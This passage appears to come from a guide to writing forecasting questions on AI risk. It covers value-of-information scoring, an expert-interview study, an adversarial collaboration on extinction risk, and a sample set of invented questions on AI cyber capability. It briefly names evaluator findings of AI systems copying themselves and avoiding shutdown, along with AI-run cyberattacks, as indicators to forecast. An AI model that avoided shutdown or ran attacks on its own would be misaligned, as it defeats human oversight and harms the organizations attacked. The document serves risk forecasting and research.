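D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability forecast is from another. The result is how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score on U to improve from learning the earlier answer. The largest possible improvement comes from learning U itself, so McCaslin and colleagues report each question's VOI as a percentage of that maximum. In the example, the percentages are 0.24% for the 60% threshold, 0.8% for the 80% threshold and 11.6% for the event.

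By this measure the event question is worth 49 times as much as the easy benchmark question, not eight times. For small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so it favors questions with rare but dramatic answers. A writer who compares figures from two sources has to check that both used the same measure. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, gives code for the formula that labels its result as bits but uses base-10 logarithms. This error doesn't affect the percentages, because the base cancels out.

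Neither measure accounts for the decision. Suppose a power company will buy backup control systems only if it thinks the risk is above 2%. Neither benchmark question could change its decision, and the event question has a 5% chance of doing so. If its limit were 0.8%, it would buy now. The 60% threshold has a 10% chance of changing that decision, the 80% threshold a 50% chance, and the event question a 95% chance, because a No would lower the risk to 0.6%. Timing also matters, since an attack on a hospital network may come too late for the company to prepare.

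The inputs are also the forecaster's guesses about how their own views will change, and the epidemic forecasts conditional on a high virology score suggest that such guesses can be far off.

### The conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues used their measure to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions than forecasting platforms do. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely by some earlier date and would raise that estimate a lot. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch is an event that happens or doesn't, and each path ends with the estimated risk given those outcomes.

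A separate team turned the experts' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. For comparison, they also rated ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, most chosen because they had many forecasters.

Nine of the 13 interview questions rated in full had a higher VOI than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues point out that platforms don't try to maximize VOI, so it isn't surprising that a deliberate attempt did better.

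The superforecasters and a second group of 11 experts, all worried about AI, valued different questions. These are the average percentages of the maximum VOI:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
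| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence (a popular platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters tended to favor questions about concrete harms, while the experts favored questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. The last row also weakens the headline result, because the ninefold advantage comes from the superforecasters' ratings alone. The experts found one of the popular questions more informative than several from the interviews.

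Only four to six experts rated each question, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The 2030 question that ranked highest did so largely because of one superforecaster, who thought it only 0.5% likely but said that a Yes would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. This person was in effect assigning half of the total risk to one scenario. Without that answer, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage would shrink to roughly sixfold.

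The one-minute ratings were a poor way to filter questions. For the experts' shortlist, the researchers had colleagues who knew the experts' views stand in for them. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions and last among the superforecasters'. Question writers shouldn't assume that people who know a group well can choose questions for it.

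The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, or using language models for some of the work. *The promise of conditional forecasting* reports a 2023 contest in which participants, without knowing who or what had written each question, found those from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative, on average, than those written by people in the room. The contest was too small to be conclusive.

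### What would change both sides' minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks neither group had moved far towards the other, and the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the skeptics.

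They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Most skeptics found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years of stronger models passed without one. Commonly discussed topics, including progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, were not strong cruxes.

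This supports asking what outside evaluators find, as well as what scores models get. But the institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Both studies also concern extinction or something close to it, while a platform is more likely to ask about cyberattacks and outbreaks. The studies aren't independent, because all eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions had taken part in the collaboration. The superforecasters were skeptics and the experts were worried, so nobody can tell whether the two groups differed because of their skills or their views.

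### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for the chance of one event given the answer to another question. Forecasting platforms usually post these in pairs, one for a Yes on the condition and one for a No. They score only the forecast whose condition came true and annul the other. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has the extinction question, four of the study's best indicators, and four pairs, each linking one indicator to extinction.

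Conditional forecasts reflect correlation, not necessarily causation. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a steep carbon tax looks useless because governments would adopt it only after Florida was under water. Similarly, a very high score on a cyber test might lead a developer to restrict its model, so forecasters could reasonably expect less harm after a higher score, even if the ability itself is dangerous. Karger and colleagues suggest asking about a policy as if it took effect immediately. This avoids the problem, but nobody can ever check the answers against real outcomes.

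Small changes in the condition can determine whether it raises or lowers the forecast. In the conditional-trees study, experts thought extinction would be about twice as likely if AI systems stopped many people from voting or using their money. A reader objected that such a warning might lead governments to act. Avital Morris, a co-author, replied that the sample was small and that in the adversarial collaboration the concerned group, which included many of the same people, had lowered its estimate when the warning involved many deaths or heavy damage. A conditional question should therefore describe the kind of incident precisely rather than use a phrase like "warning shot".

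### Five questions on cyber capability

This set is for a government agency that wants to know whether AI systems are making severe cyberattacks more likely. Test W and Developer D are invented. Test W has 120 tasks in simulated company networks with active defenders, and the best score so far is 35%. Early forecasters put the chance of reaching the 60% threshold at about half.

**The score.** *Will any AI system score at least 60% on Test W by December 31, 2027?*

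- *Tasks.* All 120 tasks of version 1.0 count, and a task that the tester did not run counts as a failure.
- *Attempts and cost.* A system solves a task if any of five attempts succeeds. The five attempts together may cost up to $500 per task.
- *Models.* Any model counts, released or not. The tester switches its safeguards off.
- *Testers.* The test's makers or a national AI security institute may run it. So may a developer, if the makers verify the transcripts.
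- *Dates.* The tester finishes by December 31, 2027 and publishes by January 31, 2028. Later corrections don't matter.
- *Fallback.* If the makers replace version 1.0, the new version counts once they have run at least five models on both and published the score that corresponds to 60%. Otherwise version 1.0 still counts. If nobody publishes a new score, the best earlier one stands.

The question about the rating is *By December 31, 2027, who will have stated that one of Developer D's models meets D's definition of Critical for cybersecurity?* The possible answers are D only, an outside body only, both, and neither.

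- *Definition.* The background text quotes D's current definition, which applies even if D later changes it.
- *Statement.* D must name the model and state that it meets the definition. Treating a model as Critical, or being unable to rule it out, doesn't count.
- *Outside bodies.* METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation count, as do their successors. The body must have tested the model itself. It needn't use the word "Critical" if three judges, named in advance, agree that its published findings meet every part of the definition.
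- *Fallback.* Silence counts as no statement. If D abolishes the level, an outside body can still apply the old definition.

If a question asks who made the statement, its writer doesn't have to choose between requiring both statements and accepting either. Forecasters' probabilities for "an outside body only" also show how much they distrust D.

**The count of attacks.** *How many attack campaigns against real organizations will begin in 2027 in which an AI system did most of the work for a human attacker?*

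- *Event.* Someone must gain access to an organization's non-public systems or disrupt them. A campaign counts once, however many victims it has.
- *The AI's part.* The source must say that an AI system carried out most of the operation, or give a share above 50%. Systems that break in on their own initiative belong to a separate question.
- *Sources.* The victim, the developer of the AI system, a court or a national cybersecurity agency must publish the finding.
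- *Dates.* The date of the first break-in or disruption decides, in Coordinated Universal Time. The resolver accepts findings published by June 30, 2028.
- *Fallback.* If sources disagree about the AI's part, the three judges decide. If no source has published anything by the deadline, the answer is zero.

**The severe attack.** *Will a cyberattack that begins in 2028, and in which AI played an essential part, cause at least $1 billion in damage?*

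- *Damage.* Lost income, repairs and ransom payments count, and falls in share prices don't. The figure comes from a national government, a victim's audited accounts or an insurance industry estimate.
- *The AI's part.* The three judges decide whether the attack would probably have caused less than $1 billion in damage without AI.
- *Dates.* The first disruption must happen in 2028, and the evidence must be public by December 31, 2029. The resolver settles a Yes as soon as the judges have voted.
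- *Fallback.* If no eligible source gives a figure, the answer is No.
- *Companion question.* The same question without the condition on AI runs alongside, to show how much of the risk would exist anyway.

**The conditional pair.** *If the score question resolves Yes, will the severe-attack question resolve Yes? And if the score question resolves No?*

- *Dates.* Forecasting on the pair closes on December 31, 2027, before the period for the severe attack opens.
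- *Scoring.* The platform scores the forecast whose condition came true and annuls the other. If it annuls either of the underlying questions, it annuls both forecasts.
- *Consistency.* Each forecaster also answers the two underlying questions. If the four numbers don't fit together, the platform shows the forecaster the mismatch and asks whether they want to revise.

The severe-attack question covers a different year from the attack count so that no single event can help resolve both. If both covered 2027, one disaster would raise the count and settle the severe-attack question. *The promise of conditional forecasting* rules out indicators that share criteria with the ultimate question, because part of the answer would then predict itself.

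Suppose forecasters give the high score a 50% chance and put the risk of a severe attack at 4% after a Yes and 2% after a No. The overall risk should then be 3%. The VOI of the score question is about 1.3% of the maximum, close to what the superforecasters gave some of the better interview questions. One year's outcome won't show whether 4% and 2% were good estimates. The pair is useful mainly because it makes forecasters say how much they think a test score matters.

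### Reading the answers together

The set is most informative when its answers don't seem to fit together. Each pattern has several explanations, and the agency can look for further evidence to choose among them:

| Pattern | Possible explanations | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| High score, few AI-run campaigns, no severe attack | Safeguards and defenders are working, attackers are slow to change, or the test is a poor stand-in | Whether the high-scoring model was on public sale |
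| High score, but nobody says "Critical" | D's bar is higher than 60% on Test W, or outside bodies lack access | Which models the outside bodies have tested |
| Low score, many AI-run campaigns | Older models are good enough for attackers, or investigators are looking harder | Which models the attackers used |
| "Critical" from D and an outside body, but a low score | Nobody has run Test W on that model | Whether the test's makers can get access to it |
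| Severe attack in 2028 after a low score | AI helped in a way that Test W doesn't cover, or the judges were generous | The damage in comparable attacks without AI |

The most common puzzling pattern will probably be high benchmark scores with no severe attack. One year without such an attack is very weak evidence that the scores were meaningless.

The attack count is more informative. Suppose the agency would expect eight AI-run campaigns in the year if the ability that Test W measures carries over to real attacks, and three if it doesn't. Suppose also that the number varies around these averages as independent events would (a Poisson distribution). A count of three is then nearly eight times as likely if the ability doesn't carry over than if it does.

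That conclusion depends on what share of campaigns is detected. If investigators detect only half, the agency should expect to hear of four campaigns if the ability carries over and 1.5 if it doesn't. A count of three then favors the view that the ability carries over, by about 1.6 to 1. Because the same count can support either view, the set also needs a question about reporting, such as how many of the ten largest developers will publish a report on misuse of their models during 2027.

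### Testing a draft

Before publishing a question, the writer can test it for flaws. McCaslin and colleagues drafted several versions of each question. For each one, they imagined cases that would wrongly produce a Yes or a No, and considered how hard that version would be to settle and how much effort it would require from forecasters.

Testing the severe-attack question above on two imagined cases reveals a gap. If an attack begins on December 30, 2027 and does most of its damage in January, the rule on dates excludes it, which is harsh but clear. If an insurer estimates the damage at between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion, the rules don't settle whether the attack counts. One more sentence would fix this by stating that the midpoint of a range counts and that the median is used if several eligible sources give figures.

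The writer can't test a draft alone, because they know what they meant. Two people who had no part in the drafting should each settle the same ten imagined cases without talking to each other. If they would disagree on one plausible case in ten, ten cases have a 65% chance of showing at least one disagreement. If they would disagree on one in five, the chance is 89%. The writer can use the disagreements to find which sentences to change. Such a check might have helped the adversarial collaboration. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about it was confused by several definitions and thought that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others on its list.

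Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) give the best figures on how often careful questions fail, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their company, FutureSearch, had AI agents write forecasting questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then checked each question separately for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could settle it. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

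A human forecaster carefully resolved 100 of the questions the agents kept and found that three needed annulment, which suggests a rate of about 4%, with a plausible range from 1% to 8%. Metaculus' historical rate is about 8%. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because they discarded nine in ten drafts and their questions all closed within three months. Longer-running questions on AI-enabled attacks will probably be annulled more often. Even at 8%, a set with four unconditional questions would have a 28% chance of at least one annulment, if annulments were independent.

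In all three failed cases, the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown stopped the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the named sources didn't publish the data needed to resolve the question. The easiest check is therefore to try answering last year's version of the question from the named source. If the writer can't do that, the resolver will probably have the same problem next year.

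The three agents that settled the questions, all copies of the same model, also failed to agree on 131 of the 1,499. The two with identical instructions disagreed on 70. A writer can still use two AI agents as a quick first test of a draft, but their agreement doesn't prove that the wording is clear, since they may make the same mistake.

Questions that require proof that something did not happen were among the hardest to settle. News coverage would reveal a large military attack, but it might not mention that a government had added five names to a sanctions list, so finding no report of such a change proves little. An AI-run campaign against a small company might also go unreported. The fallback should therefore say what the resolver does after finding nothing. In the attack count above, the resolver would answer zero. Forecasters then know that they are predicting confirmed campaigns, and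 the agency should describe the forecast that way when it passes it on.
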